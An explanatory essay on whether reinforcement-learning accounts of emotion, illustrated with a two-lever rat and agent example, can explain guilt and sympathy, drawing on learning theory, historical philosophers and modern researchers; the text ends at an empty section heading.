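# Can Pleasure and Pain Signals Give Rise to Guilt and Sympathy?

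## What reward-based accounts of emotion claim

Reward-based accounts of emotion explain emotions by how an animal, a person or a machine processes reward and punishment. They grew out of the study of animal learning and reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns how to act from numerical feedback. They are best developed for emotions about one's own fortunes, such as joy, fear and disappointment. Guilt and sympathy are harder to explain this way because both usually concern what happens to someone else.

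A rat can press either of two levers for food, but one of them also shocks the rat in the next compartment. The first rat remembers being shocked itself and can foresee what each lever will do. Is that enough for it to feel sorry for its neighbour, or to be troubled afterwards by what it did? Or would the rat, or a robot in the same position, learn only which lever brings more reward?

### What a reward learner has to work with

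A reward signal is a number, or in an animal a nerve signal, that indicates how good or bad the present moment is for a learner. A cleaning robot might receive +1 for emptying dust into a bin and −1 for breaking a vase. The term does not specify whether the learner feels anything. Felt pleasure and pain are conscious experiences, and their relation to reward signals is a separate dispute.

Rewards often come long after the acts that earned them, so the learner also needs to learn values, which are estimates of how much reward will follow from a situation or an act. The book chapter *Frustration due to reward prediction error* gives the example of a delivery robot that often drives to the town hall. At first it has to work out a route each time. After many trips, it has stored a number for each building on the way, based on how close that building is to the town hall, so it can just move to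 the neighbouring building with the best number.

The learner corrects its estimates by means of the prediction error, the difference between what it expected and what the latest reward and its new estimate imply. Because the calculation compares estimates made at successive moments, researchers call it the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward just received, Q(s, a) is the learned value of the act a just taken in situation s, and Q(s′, a′) is the learned value of the next act in the next situation. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

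Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for cleaning a certain room and nothing for getting there. The discount factor is 0.9, and early in training the robot values driving down the corridor at 0.5. When it reaches the open door, it has received no reward yet, but it values going in and cleaning at 1. The prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the robot raises its estimate for the corridor from 0.5 to 0.54. Over many trips the estimate climbs to 0.9 and the error shrinks to zero. If the robot then finds the door locked and nothing else worth doing there, the error is 0 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. *Frustration due to reward prediction error* also uses a locked door to show that bad news can produce an error well before any reward is due.

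A robot that has only learned values acts from something like habit. It picks the act with the highest learned value without predicting where that act leads. Planning means choosing an act by imagining its consequences and estimating their value. This also requires a model of the world, which predicts what situation will follow from each act, and a reward model, a learned function that estimates the reward of situations, including imagined ones. Planning is flexible but takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible sequences of acts grows exponentially with the number of steps.

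Learned values are a kind of memory, but they keep only an average. The corridor's value of 0.9 contains no information about any particular trip. To look back on a particular act, an agent needs memory for episodes. The two kinds of memory seem to be linked in people. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls reports major connections to the hippocampal memory system from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that computes reward value. These connections allow the brain to store rewards and punishers as part of a remembered episode. Rolls adds that recalling such an event can produce an emotion just as the event itself can.

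### Emotions as responses to rewards and punishers

Rolls defines emotions as states that occur when a reward or a punisher arrives, stops or fails to come. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will escape or avoid. Rolls therefore calls food itself a reward, whereas reinforcement learning uses the word for the number that the food produces. Praise or a pleasant touch brings happiness, an angry face brings fear, and the end of a pain brings relief. When an expected reward fails to come, the individual feels frustration or anger if it can do something about it, and sadness if it can't.

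Rolls derives many emotions from this short list. He estimates that there are about 100 unlearned rewards and punishers, each specified by different genes, and holds that missing an ice cream is a different emotional state from missing a caress. Learned associations add many more. *Animal emotion*, a paper on how to define emotion across species, classes his definition as prescriptive, meaning that it stipulates what counts as an emotion. Researchers can therefore use the same measure in rats and people, which is whether the subject will work to get something or to escape it. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* adopts a similar definition that also covers anything that predicts a reward or a punisher, and uses the term "affective states" to avoid everyday ideas about human emotion.

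Rolls's account includes guilt, which he groups with conflict as a state that can arise when one stimulus is associated with both a reward and a punisher. This description is too broad to distinguish guilt from other states. A hot drink that tastes good and burns the tongue has both associations, but it doesn't make anyone feel guilty. The description omits who acted and who was harmed.

Rolls also argues that emotions are strong while an individual is acting for the sake of a goal, and much weaker once the behaviour has become a habit. The usual test for habit is to feed an animal until it no longer wants the food. If it still presses a lever for food, it is acting from habit, because an animal working for the food would stop at once. If Rolls is right, a rat that has come to shock its neighbour by habit should show little emotion about it, even if it showed more at first.

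### Joy, distress, hope and fear

In *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018), the computer scientist Joost Broekens instead ties emotion to the prediction error. He proposes that joy is a positive error and distress a negative one. He prefers the error to the reward mainly because emotions are relative. Someone who has just lost half of a million and someone who has just won a first half-million own the same amount but have opposite feelings. Joy also fades as the same reward is repeated, and if the reward then fails to appear, the reaction is negative. Likewise, on the corridor robot's hundredth trip, the open door produces no error, but the locked one produces a large error.

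According to this theory, hope and fear are anticipated prediction errors. Broekens gives the example of his six-year-old son, who climbed on rocks without fear. Later, the boy looked down into a deep ravine while his mother held on to him, and she was afraid, although the climbing had been objectively more dangerous. She could imagine him falling and her life becoming far worse as a result, while the boy imagined nothing like that.

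An earlier version of the theory, presented in *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning* (Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker, 2014), did not use imagination. It derived joy and distress from the learner's update signal, and treated a high learned value of the present situation as hope and a negative one as fear. A simulated agent that collected rewards in a maze reproduced several patterns known from psychology. Joy and distress appeared before hope and fear, joy wore off, and fear died away over time. However, the simulations did not confirm that lower expectations reduce hope and make joy more intense.

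An agent whose hope and fear are simply its learned value can miss both emotions, because a learned value is an average. Suppose one path leads with equal chances to a gain of 1 or a loss of 1, and another leads nowhere. Both paths have a learned value of 0, so the agent has neither hope nor fear on either one. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2016), in *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore had their agent plan. It imagines many possible futures and, for each imagined outcome, multiplies the probability of reaching it by the prediction error it would bring. Hope is the highest of these products and fear is the lowest. Ignoring discounting, hope on the risky path is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and fear is 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, so the agent has both at once, like a person waiting for a medical result.

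Their experiments show how far fear and hope depend on planning. In one, an agent had to get past a cliff edge on slippery ground. When it simulated 100 futures, each up to four steps long, it produced a fear signal at every distance tested, up to four steps from the drop. When it simulated only two steps ahead, or only 15 futures, it sometimes missed the cliff from three or four steps away and produced no fear signal. In another experiment, a simulated taxi had to deliver a passenger, and the drop-off failed 30% of the time. The agent had no hope signal even after its first success, because nothing in its experience suggested that delivery could fail. The signal appeared only after the first failed drop-off.

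These results show that certain quantities inside a learner rise and fall as hope and fear do. That makes them candidates for functional emotions, states that play an emotion's part in learning and behaviour whether or not anyone feels them. Broekens does not claim that such machines feel anything. The labels are also open to argument, because researchers can translate an agent's sense of control into two quite different but equally plausible formulas, as he points out in *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*. He asks for shared benchmark tests to settle such choices. Researchers still use the theory, sometimes for modest purposes. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) average the size of a simulated cleaning robot's last five prediction errors, ignoring whether they are good or bad, and propose the result as a signal to show human teachers when a robot is learning.

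The order in which emotions appear in infants gives the theory some independent support. Babies begin with undifferentiated pleasure and distress. Joy and sadness follow by three months, anger at around four to six months, and fear usually at seven or eight, roughly as expected if fear needs a model of the future and distress does not. But infant development also reveals a gap in the theory. Broekens concedes that pride, shame and anger require a concept of agency, the idea that someone did something. Reinforcement learners do not start with one. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of attempts to give machines emotions, adds two practical obstacles. Social life has no measure of reward as clear as a battery level or a won game, and it is often hard to tell which of one's actions caused another person's reaction.

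### What guilt and sympathy would require

Guilt is an unpleasant state about something a person has done or failed to do, and it typically makes them want to make amends. If a driver scrapes a parked car at night in an empty street and feels guilty, the guilt is about that past act. Worry about a repair bill is a kind of fear, because it is about the future.

Guilt should also vary with responsibility. If another car had pushed the driver into the parked one, the dent would be the same but the driver would feel much less guilt. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) try to measure this difference by reanalysing data from 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves and a partner. In other rounds, the partner chose for both. They define guilt as the extra drop in happiness when a partner's bad result follows from one's own choice rather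 than the partner's. This is the right comparison, but the data do not establish the effect, since the estimated drop was 1.1 with a standard error of 7.4 (p = 0.44).

Guilt, unlike fear of punishment, persists even when nobody can find out. If a driver damages someone's car unseen and feels uneasy only until discovery becomes impossible, that unease was fear. Guilt must also motivate repair, such as leaving a note or paying for the damage. An ordinary punisher teaches avoidance, so the driver might learn to stay off that street or away from the car's owner without repairing the harm.

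Sympathy is concern at another's bad state that aims at the other's good. It is easily confused with emotional contagion, which is coming to share another's feeling, with or without concern for the other. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025) describes an experiment in which a rat had learned to freeze at a tone that came before a mild shock. An inexperienced rat placed with it began to freeze at the tone too. The second rat had picked up a useful warning, but it did not freeze for the other rat's sake. Charron and her colleagues use "sympathetic concern" as another name for emotional contagion, which blurs the difference between sympathy and contagion.

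Personal distress is discomfort at another's suffering that motivates a person to relieve their own discomfort. It can look exactly like sympathy, because helping the sufferer is one way to stop the unpleasant sight. The difference shows when leaving is easier than helping. A passer-by who is distressed by the sight of an injured person can cross the road and feel better, but crossing the road doesn't resolve a sympathetic passer-by's concern, because the person is still hurt. An account of sympathy therefore has to explain a state that is about the other person, seeks their good, and persists when looking away is easy.

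### Two levers

The choice between levers comes from an experiment reported in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues, 2020). Rats chose between two levers that gave the same amount of food. The researchers then made each rat's preferred lever also shock a neighbouring rat, and the rats used that lever less. They still cut back when it gave twice as much food as the harmless one, but not when it gave three times as much. The results show that harm to a neighbour affects a rat's choices, and roughly how much, but not why. Christian Keysers, whose group ran the study, said in Neuroscience News' *Rats avoid to hurt other rats*, "We don't know whether our rats had a selfish or altruistic motivation."

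In a simple numerical example, lever A gives an agent food worth 1 and shocks a neighbour, while lever B gives food worth 0.6 and shocks no one. A purely selfish learner, whose reward signal registers only its own food, learns values of 1 for A and 0.6 for B, so it presses A. Adding memory and planning doesn't change this choice, because even if the agent foresees the neighbour's shock in every detail, its reward model assigns the shock no value. For the agent to prefer B, something has to lower A's value by more than 0.4.

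We cannot tell from the choice of B alone why the agent avoids lever A, which shocks its neighbour. Suppose the neighbour's squeals are unpleasant to hear and reduce the agent's reward from A from 1 to 0.5, so the agent presses B. Now suppose the agent can close a shutter that blocks out the noise but lowers its reward by 0.1. Lever A is then worth 0.9, and if the agent closes the shutter and goes back to A, its motive was personal distress. A sympathetic agent would have no use for the shutter, since the neighbour would still get the shock. Evidence of guilt would come later, if an agent that had pressed A gave up some of its food to make things better for the neighbour when no one was watching.

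The main answers differ over where the missing 0.4 could come from and whether it would be enough. One is that ordinary learning supplies it, because past punishment gives harmful acts a low learned value and the badness of one's own pain carries over to similar states in others, a process called self-to-other generalisation. Another is that such learning is too weak or too selfish, so evolution or a designer has to build in a social reward, a reward signal that depends on another's welfare or opinion. On a more demanding view, a penalty from either source produces only an aversion, and guilt and sympathy also require moral thought, such as the judgement that one has done wrong. The most sceptical answer is that a reward signal need not be felt at all, so an agent could press B every time, and make amends whenever it slipped, without feeling anything for its neighbour.

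## Guilt as a learned association with past punishment

The simplest way to make a harmful act less attractive is to punish it. If someone punishes the agent often enough for pressing lever A, which shocks its neighbour, the agent will come to prefer lever B. Philosophers and psychologists have long explained human conscience in much the same way, as a fear of punishment that remains after the punishment has stopped.

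### Conscience as an acquired pain

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), described conscience as a pain that comes with violating one's duty. Before the act, it is "a mass of feeling which must be broken through", and anyone who does so will probably feel it again afterwards as remorse. Mill thought this pain is usually overlaid with associations from love, fear, religion, childhood memories and the wish for other people's esteem. He believed that people acquire moral feelings much as they acquire speech, and that early training can attach those feelings to almost anything, however absurd or harmful.

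The Scottish psychologist Alexander Bain, in *Conscience Is Learned*, an extract from his book *Moral Science* (1869), argued that conscience comes mainly from punishment. Society punishes certain acts, so people come to associate them with pain. With repetition, the dread of punishment turns into an aversion to the act itself, which persists even when the person no longer thinks of the punishment. Bain compared this to the love of money. People first want money for what it buys, and some come to want it for its own sake. Similarly, a child who avoids stealing because of the penalty may grow into an adult who finds theft repugnant. This would explain why a driver who scrapes a parked car can feel guilty without expecting anyone to find out.

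Bain's main evidence was that people feel remorse for breaking rules that have nothing to do with harm. He wrote that a gentleman who broke the code of honour often suffered more than he would have over a moral offence, and that customs of dress and diet could produce the same pangs. Bain offered these examples as common knowledge, and he generalised about foreign customs without supporting observations. Still, people do feel guilty about breaking rules even when no one is harmed, which is hard to explain if guilt is only a response to someone's suffering.

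Both writers thought that conscience draws on more than punishment. Bain held that self-interest and sympathy are natural and strengthen conscience, although he did not consider them the strictly moral part of it. Mill went further and held that purely artificial associations dissolve when people analyse them, so a sense of duty lasts only if it has a natural basis, such as the desire to live in unity with others. If he is right, someone who realises that their horror of leaving food on a plate comes only from childhood scoldings should gradually lose it, while their guilt about cruelty should survive a similar discovery. Bain's account gives no reason to expect this difference.

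### How an animal comes to fear its own act

Twentieth-century psychologists described the mechanism in more detail, using Pavlov's work on conditioning. Pavlov's dogs heard a bell before they got food, and eventually the bell alone made them salivate. Conditioning also works with pain in place of food. Richard Solomon's survey of experiments, *Punishment* (1964), describes a hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food and then gets a brief, intense shock when it presses. The rat lets go within a fifth of a second, freezes and breathes heavily. Solomon supposes that it comes to fear whatever it sensed when the shock arrived, including the sight and touch of the lever and the feel of pressing it.

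The sensations of an animal's own movement matter most for guilt, because guilt is about something one has done. The psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer, whom Solomon quotes, argued in 1960 that these sensations distinguish punishment from other training with shocks. A rat that learns to run when a buzzer sounds before a shock becomes afraid of the buzzer, but a rat that is shocked for its own act becomes afraid of the sensations the act produces, and it can end the fear by stopping. Another review, by Church (1963), found that a painful stimulus suppresses an act more when it depends on the act than when it does not, which supports the idea that animals notice the link between the act and the pain.

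Mowrer wrote about punishment in general, but Hans Eysenck (1980), in *The Development of Morality in Adolescence*, applied the same kind of conditioning to conscience. He observed that few people would commit a crime in front of a policeman, and asked what restrains them when no policeman is there. Knowing the rules can't be enough, he argued, since criminals know them too. He proposed that conscience restrains people by punishing wrongdoing with guilt and anxiety. The misdeed is like Pavlov's bell, and the scolding or smack that follows is like the food. After thousands of such occasions, the misdeed causes fear by itself. In Raine's example, from *Classical conditioning, arousal, and crime*, parents scold a child for stealing a cookie. After several scoldings, the sight of a cookie, or even the thought of taking one, makes the child uneasy.

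Eysenck thought language explains how a fear of taking cookies becomes a conscience that also covers fraud. Parents call hitting, lying and stealing "naughty", and the shared label helps spread the fear from one act to the others. Eysenck accepted that the resulting conscience depends entirely on what the parents choose to punish. In a passage that Raine quotes, he predicted that a child who conditions easily and grows up among thieves will be conditioned to be a "good" thief.

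### From a learned fear to remorse and amends

A reinforcement learner can go through similar steps. Suppose a keeper looks after the agent and its neighbour. When the agent presses A, the neighbour cries out, and the keeper sometimes comes and punishes the agent. The agent first learns a negative value for the keeper's arrival. Over repeated trials, it passes this value back to the cry, then to the press, and finally to reaching for the lever. If the agent remembers episodes, it can later recall the press and the cry, and the memory brings back their negative value. If it can plan, it meets the same cues whenever it imagines pressing A. Recalling the press in this way resembles Mill's remorse, and imagining it beforehand resembles the mass of feeling that stands in the way of the act.

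In Broekens's theory, emotions are prediction errors that serve as feedback, changing how someone is inclined to act. He counts a thought as an event because imagining or remembering something changes a person's state. In depressive rumination, he says, each bad thought causes misery by setting off a negative error, as if the event were happening again. Applied to guilt, the theory implies that recalling a harmful act produces a negative error, which lowers the act's value and so weakens the motive to repeat it.

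However, Broekens thinks guilt is more than a bad feeling about a past act. He writes that it requires the ability to tell oneself from others, imagine being in another's place, see that one caused the harm and judge how bad it is, presumably by reference to one's own body. He therefore thinks a child of eighteen months can't feel guilt. Punishment might give such a child a strong aversion to pulling the cat's tail, but it would not teach them what the cat feels.

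Learning theorists also have a good explanation for amends, which conditioned fear alone seems to leave out. In the two-process theory that Solomon favours, the learner comes to fear certain cues and also learns to do whatever ends the punishment or the fear. If apologising has usually cut a scolding short, a child will learn to apologise. Similarly, suppose the agent expects to lose 1 after pressing A, but the keeper has always relented when the agent gave the neighbour food worth 0.3. The agent then loses less by giving up the food. If the cry alone sets off the dread, the agent may hand over the food even when the keeper is away.

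A problem with this reply is that the agent would learn any response that ended the punishment, so if hiding had worked as well as sharing, it would hide. Its amends would help the neighbour only because the keeper had insisted on that kind of amends. Mowrer himself came to give repair a larger role, stressing the healing value of confession and restitution. According to José María Gondra, he had earlier argued in his writings on psychotherapy that guilt can cause anxiety, and that therapists were wrong to overlook this as a source of neurosis. In these writings guilt produces the anxiety, whereas on the conditioning view guilt is a learned anxiety.

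### Why the aversion can outlast the punishment

Bain observed that an aversion can persist without further punishment, but he did not explain why. The example of the two levers provides an explanation. Pressing A still brings food worth 1, while pressing B brings food worth 0.6. The keeper punishes half of the presses of A, at random, with a penalty of 2, an average loss of 1 per press. The learned value of A settles at about 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent prefers B.

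Suppose the keeper leaves for good. Pressing A would again be worth 1, but the agent presses only B, so it never learns that the punishment has stopped, and its estimate of A stays at 0. Years later, a visitor would see an agent that refuses to hurt its neighbour even though nobody could punish it, and might well conclude that it has a conscience.

Animals can behave in much the same way. Solomon describes a 1943 experiment in which John Whiting and Mowrer rewarded rats for taking one route to food, then punished them for taking it. When the rats gave up that route, the researchers opened another route to the food, and the rats never used the old one again. Solomon concludes that even very weak punishment can have long-lasting effects if the animal has another way to get what it wants, as our agent does with lever B. In preliminary observations at his laboratory, researchers swatted puppies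 with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. When the puppies later had only horsemeat, they starved themselves to death.

According to Solomon, in most experiments where the effects of punishment soon wore off, the animal had no other way to get food, so it had to risk punishment or go hungry. The effect also depends on the strength of the shock, ranging from merely alerting the animal at about 0.1 milliamperes to completely stopping the punished behaviour at about 4 milliamperes.

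The aversion is also certain to last only if the agent never tries A again. Suppose it sometimes does, with a learning rate of 0.1. Each unpunished press then moves its estimate for A, which starts at 0, a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. After nine such presses the estimate is 0.61, which is higher than the estimate for B. Learned aversion therefore explains restraint better than it explains guilt. Someone who has never broken a promise can't learn that nothing would happen. But on this account, someone who often breaks promises and gets away with it would feel less guilty each time, until the feeling disappeared.

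Learners can also find out when an act is safe. Solomon gives the example of a housebroken dog, which relieves itself outdoors but not indoors because it has been punished only indoors. He recommends this kind of training to produce "a highly reliable dog or child". An agent could learn in the same way that pressing A is safe whenever the keeper is out. To give the agent a conscience that works when it is alone, the keeper must stop it from learning this, for example by returning unpredictably or watching through a window.

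The social psychologist Solomon Asch raised a different objection in 1952, quoted in the notes to Bain's text. People sometimes feel that they have acted wrongly when they have no punishment to fear, and they sometimes expect punishment without feeling that they have done anything wrong. Bain can explain the first case, because an aversion can outlast the threat that created it, but the second is harder for him to explain. A motorist who has paid ten parking fines may dread another and still feel no guilt about parking. Eysenck could answer that nobody called parking "naughty" when the motorist was a child. In that case, guilt depends on the label as well as the pain, and it may require an idea of wrongdoing.

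### Punishment before and after the act

If guilt is a learned fear, the timing of the punishment should matter, because fear attaches to whatever the learner senses just before the pain. A child scolded while reaching for a cookie should come to fear reaching, and so resist temptation better. A child scolded after eating the cookie should mainly come to fear the aftermath, and so give in more easily but feel worse afterwards.

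Solomon, Lucille Turner and Michael Lessac tested the first half of this prediction in an experiment published in 1968. They offered dogs a choice between horsemeat and less appetising dry food. If a dog ate the meat, the experimenter hit it with a rolled-up newspaper at once, after 5 seconds or after 15 seconds, depending on the dog's group. All three groups learned to leave the meat alone while the experimenter was present. The researchers then left each dog, now hungry, alone with both foods. Dogs that had been hit at once held out for about two weeks on average. Those hit after 15 seconds held out for only a few minutes, and the 5-second group fell in between.

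Justin Aronfreed and Arthur Reber reported a similar result with boys in 1965. An adult repeatedly asked each boy to choose one of two toys, and told him off if he chose the more attractive one. The adult told some boys off as they reached for the toy, and others only after they had picked it up. When the adult left the room, most of the boys in the first group left an attractive toy alone, while most of those in the second group picked it up. Aronfreed's explanation was that boys in the first group became anxious when they intended to reach for the toy, which could stop them, while the others became anxious only after they had picked it up.

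There is less evidence that late punishment makes guilt worse. Solomon's informal observations of puppies fit the prediction. Puppies swatted as they approached the meat rarely gave in and showed little distress when they did, while those swatted after eating some gave in more readily and then cowered, even though nobody had punished them that time. But a cowering puppy may simply expect another blow. Also, in both experiments the punisher had always been present during training. The dogs and boys had never had a chance to learn that the rule did not apply in private, so their restraint does not show that a learned aversion would last once they learned this.

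The effect of delay also helps explain why people scold one another. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that disapproval is a quick, low-effort substitute for natural consequences. A farmer whose crop fails can't easily tell whether the seed, the weather or the method was to blame, but an experienced neighbour can frown at a bad method while the farmer is using it. The need for a substitute is even clearer when someone harms others, because the harm may have no natural consequences for the person who causes it.

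### Accidents and deliberate harm

People usually feel guiltier about harm they chose to do than about harm they caused by accident. A learned fear of punishment does not automatically produce this difference. In the two-lever example, suppose the agent has learned that its neighbour's cry predicts an average punishment of −1. It knows that lever A brings food worth 1, so it values pressing A at 1 − 1 = 0.

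The agent now presses A on purpose, as learners sometimes do to check an option they rate lower. It gets the food and hears the cry. Ignoring discounting, the prediction error is 1 (the food) − 1 (the cry) − 0 (the value it expected) = 0. Next, it stumbles against A while crossing its cage, an action it expected to have a value of 0. This time it hears the cry but gets no food, so the error is 0 − 1 − 0 = −1. If guilt is a negative prediction error, the agent feels guilty about the accident but not about the deliberate harm.

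The two errors differ because the stumble released no food. If it had, both errors would be 0, but deliberate harm would still cause no more guilt than an accident. Some guilt after an accident is unsurprising, since people often feel terrible about injuries they could not have prevented. It is much stranger that the agent feels nothing when it harms its neighbour on purpose.

The agent feels nothing because it already expected the punishment. On its first press, before it had learned about the cry or the keeper, it expected only food worth 1. If the keeper then punished it by 2, the error was 1 − 2 − 1 = −2. As the agent learned what to expect, the average error shrank to zero. Guilt would therefore be strongest in offenders who did not know what would follow, and would disappear in those who knew and still went ahead. Broekens accepts the same logic for fear, holding that someone whose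 learned values already fully reflect a bad outcome will not feel afraid when they imagine it.

One reply is that guilt lies in learned value rather than prediction error. After the cry, the agent's situation has a value of −1 whether it pressed the lever on purpose or stumbled against it. This removes the absurd result but makes deliberate and accidental harm equally bad. The keeper could restore the difference by punishing deliberate presses more heavily. The agent would then learn to treat the two differently, because reaching for a lever feels different from falling against it, but the distinction would come from the keeper.

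Learned value also combines the harm and the gain into one number. If A brought food worth 3, its value would be 3 − 1 = 2, and by this measure the agent would have nothing to feel guilty about. People can feel very guilty about harm that benefited them greatly, so the agent would have to store the value of the harm separately from the total.

A more promising reply appeals to replayed memories. When the agent recalls a deliberate press an hour later, it has already eaten and the food no longer counts. The memory of the cry then produces an error of 0 − 1 − 0 = −1. This fits the common experience of feeling guilty only after the temptation has passed. But replaying the accident also produces an error of −1, so the deliberate press and the accident are equal again. And if each replay changes the learned value as a real event would, the feeling should wear off. With a learning rate of 0.1,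 the error shrinks by a tenth each time and is down to about −0.12 after twenty replays. People who brood over what they have done often don't recover so quickly. Broekens's explanation of rumination works only if the errors persist, so remembering must update learned values much less than experience does.

The best reply is to compare what happened with what the agent could have done. When it pressed A on purpose, it could have pressed B, and the neighbour would not have cried. Counting only the value of the cry, the difference is −1 − 0 = −1. When it stumbled, nothing it could have chosen at that moment would have prevented the cry, so the difference is −1 − (−1) = 0. Deliberate harm now scores worse, as it should. Careless accidents fall in between, because the agent could have walked more carefully. Mehta and Shah tried to measure a similar difference in people.

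An agent that plans already has most of what it needs for this. It can imagine pressing B instead of A, before or after it chooses. It must also know which outcomes depended on its choice and keep the value of the harm separate from the value of the food. None of these abilities requires a built-in concern for others.

But the −1 in this calculation is the agent's own expected punishment. If the keeper had punished the agent for pressing the harmless lever B, the same comparison would make it feel guilty about B, much as Bain's gentleman felt remorse about a breach of etiquette. The guilt is about the neighbour only if the cry is bad for the agent for some reason other than the punishment that used to follow it.

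## Sympathy as generalisation from one's own pleasure and pain

The neighbour's cry could also be bad for the agent because the agent has been shocked itself. If the badness of its own pain carries over to similar states in others, lever A loses value as soon as the agent foresees the lever's effect on the neighbour, without any punishment from a keeper. Eighteenth-century philosophers explained sympathy in roughly this way. Reward-learning researchers have recently revived the idea in a more exact form, and they disagree about whether such a feeling could last.

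### Imagining and remembering pain

An early version comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the love of fame*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume observed that people first learn of another's feeling only through outward signs, such as a sorrowful face, which give them an idea of it. He held that an idea differs from an actual feeling, which he called an impression, only in being less forceful and lively, so an idea that becomes lively enough turns into the feeling itself. He thought the extra liveliness comes from people's awareness of themselves, which is always vivid and enlivens their ideas of whatever they connect with themselves. Since all human beings resemble one another, it also enlivens, to some degree, their ideas of the feelings of anyone they meet.

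In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith explained sympathy mainly through imagination. A man whose brother is on the rack can't feel his brother's pain through his own senses, so he has to imagine what he would feel in his brother's place. The imagined pain is weaker than the real one but similar in kind. Smith also noticed that the other person's situation matters more than their expression. People blush for someone who behaves shamelessly and isn't embarrassed, and they pity a madman who is laughing and singing. They can't have caught these feelings from the other person, who doesn't have them, so they are reacting to what they would feel in that situation.

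Bain explained sympathy through memory. Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), quotes Bain's claim that the sight of someone hungry, cold or tired revives our recollection of those states, which are "painful even in idea". Darwin credits Smith with the same view, but Smith relied on imagination, which extends to pains we have never felt. People can shudder at the sight of someone on the rack without having been tortured themselves. A reward learner could use memory, by recalling an episode in which it was shocked, or imagination, by applying its reward model to a situation it has never been in.

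In Darwin's summary of this view, people relieve another's suffering to relieve their own painful feelings. This motive is personal distress, so an agent with it would close the shutter and press A.

### Darwin's objection

Darwin objected instead that Bain's mechanism does not account for the effect of love. People feel far more sympathy for someone they love than for someone they are indifferent to, but if the sight of suffering works by reviving memories, a stranger's broken leg should revive them as well as a friend's. Darwin did not think that sympathy is simply a form of love, since a mother can love her sleeping baby passionately without feeling any sympathy for it at that moment.

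Darwin himself thought that animals direct sympathy only at members of their own community, much as many animals fear particular enemies. A lion probably feels sympathy for its own young but not for another lion's. Natural selection then strengthened sympathy, because the communities with the most sympathetic members raised the most offspring. Darwin also gave learning a role. In his notes on Bain's book, *Abstract of Bain, Mental and moral science, 1868*, he wrote that habit and the expectation of good in return would make sympathy grow, independently of the selection that started it.

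Hume had partly anticipated the objection. He held that nearness, kinship, acquaintance and any special similarity of character, country or language all strengthen sympathy. As evidence, he described men of good family who lose their money and go to live among strangers. Strangers may look down on them too, but Hume thought contempt hurts most when it comes from people who are both related to us and close by. Bain could also have answered the objection, since he thought people form a habit of attending to those they love and so are affected by even slight signs of their distress.

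These replies explain why a friend's pain is more vivid than a stranger's, but they work less well for enemies. A hated brother is near, familiar and similar, so by these accounts his pain should be especially hard to bear. Something might weaken the association, but that would only make his pain matter less. It wouldn't explain why people sometimes enjoy the pain of someone they hate.

### How a reward model could extend to others

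The modern version of the idea comes from Beren Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). By empathy he means feeling and responding to others' emotions as if they were one's own. Millidge argues that the basic ability is a by-product of the way mammals learn, and that evolution only adjusted it afterwards. Most other accounts treat empathy as a special ability that evolved because it helped animals cooperate.

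His argument begins with a mismatch between the senses, which deliver an enormous amount of detail, and reward signals, which are very simple, perhaps a single number. An animal can't experience every possible situation to find out how rewarding each one is, so it needs a reward model that generalises to new situations.

The reward model works on the brain's world model rather than on raw sights and sounds. The world model compresses experience by storing common patterns once. Burning a hand has much the same causes and effects no matter whose hand it is, so an efficient world model will represent "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in much the same way. Millidge estimates that keeping the two completely separate would take at least twice as much storage and data. A reward model that generalises smoothly assigns similar values to similar representations. Once it has learned that the agent's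 own pain is bad, it will therefore assign a negative value to hers as well, even though her pain has never harmed the agent. Millidge calls this a misgeneralisation because the underlying reward signal reflects only the agent's own pleasure and pain.

He distinguishes this from understanding other people. A good world model will predict what others think and feel because such predictions are useful, but a torturer can use them too. He also distinguishes it from wincing when someone else is hit, which he attributes to a separate brain system, centred on the amygdala, that learns when the body should brace itself. He thinks this system makes a similar mistake, which produces emotional contagion, while the reward model's mistake produces the motive to help.

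The theory has an important advantage over Bain's because it attaches the negative value to the neighbour's pain, as the world model represents it, rather than to the sound of the cry. Suppose the agent's reward model assigns −3 to the neighbour's shock. If the agent closes the shutter and presses A, it expects 1 − 0.1 − 3 = −2.1, because its world model predicts that the neighbour will still be shocked. Pressing B is worth 0.6, so the agent presses B and has no use for the shutter, as should be the case for a sympathetic agent.

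However, the agent could still escape by not thinking about its neighbour. One reader of Millidge's essay gave the example of a person who likes burgers and never looks into how the meat is produced, though seeing it would horrify them. If thinking about another's pain is unpleasant, a reward learner may learn to direct its attention elsewhere to relieve its own personal distress.

Millidge's theory also partly answers Darwin, because it predicts that we empathise more when another's state looks more like our own. Suppose that the code for a friend's pain overlaps with the agent's own by 80%, and the code for a stranger's by 10%. If value carries over in proportion, the friend's shock is worth −2.4 and the stranger's −0.3. The agent will then give up food worth 0.4 to spare the friend but not the stranger. Millidge reports that people do empathise more with members of their own group, and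 more with species closely related to ours. But similarity does not explain the effect of love well. A man resembles a stranger of his own age and trade more than he resembles his newborn daughter, yet he cares far more about his daughter.

Millidge also uses the theory to explain psychopathy. If sympathy depends on a good reward model, people who lack sympathy should have other problems with reward. He notes that psychopaths often learn poorly from punishment. This fits his theory, but it fits Eysenck's equally well, since someone who learns poorly from punishment would acquire a weak conscience.

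### Simulating others and caring about them

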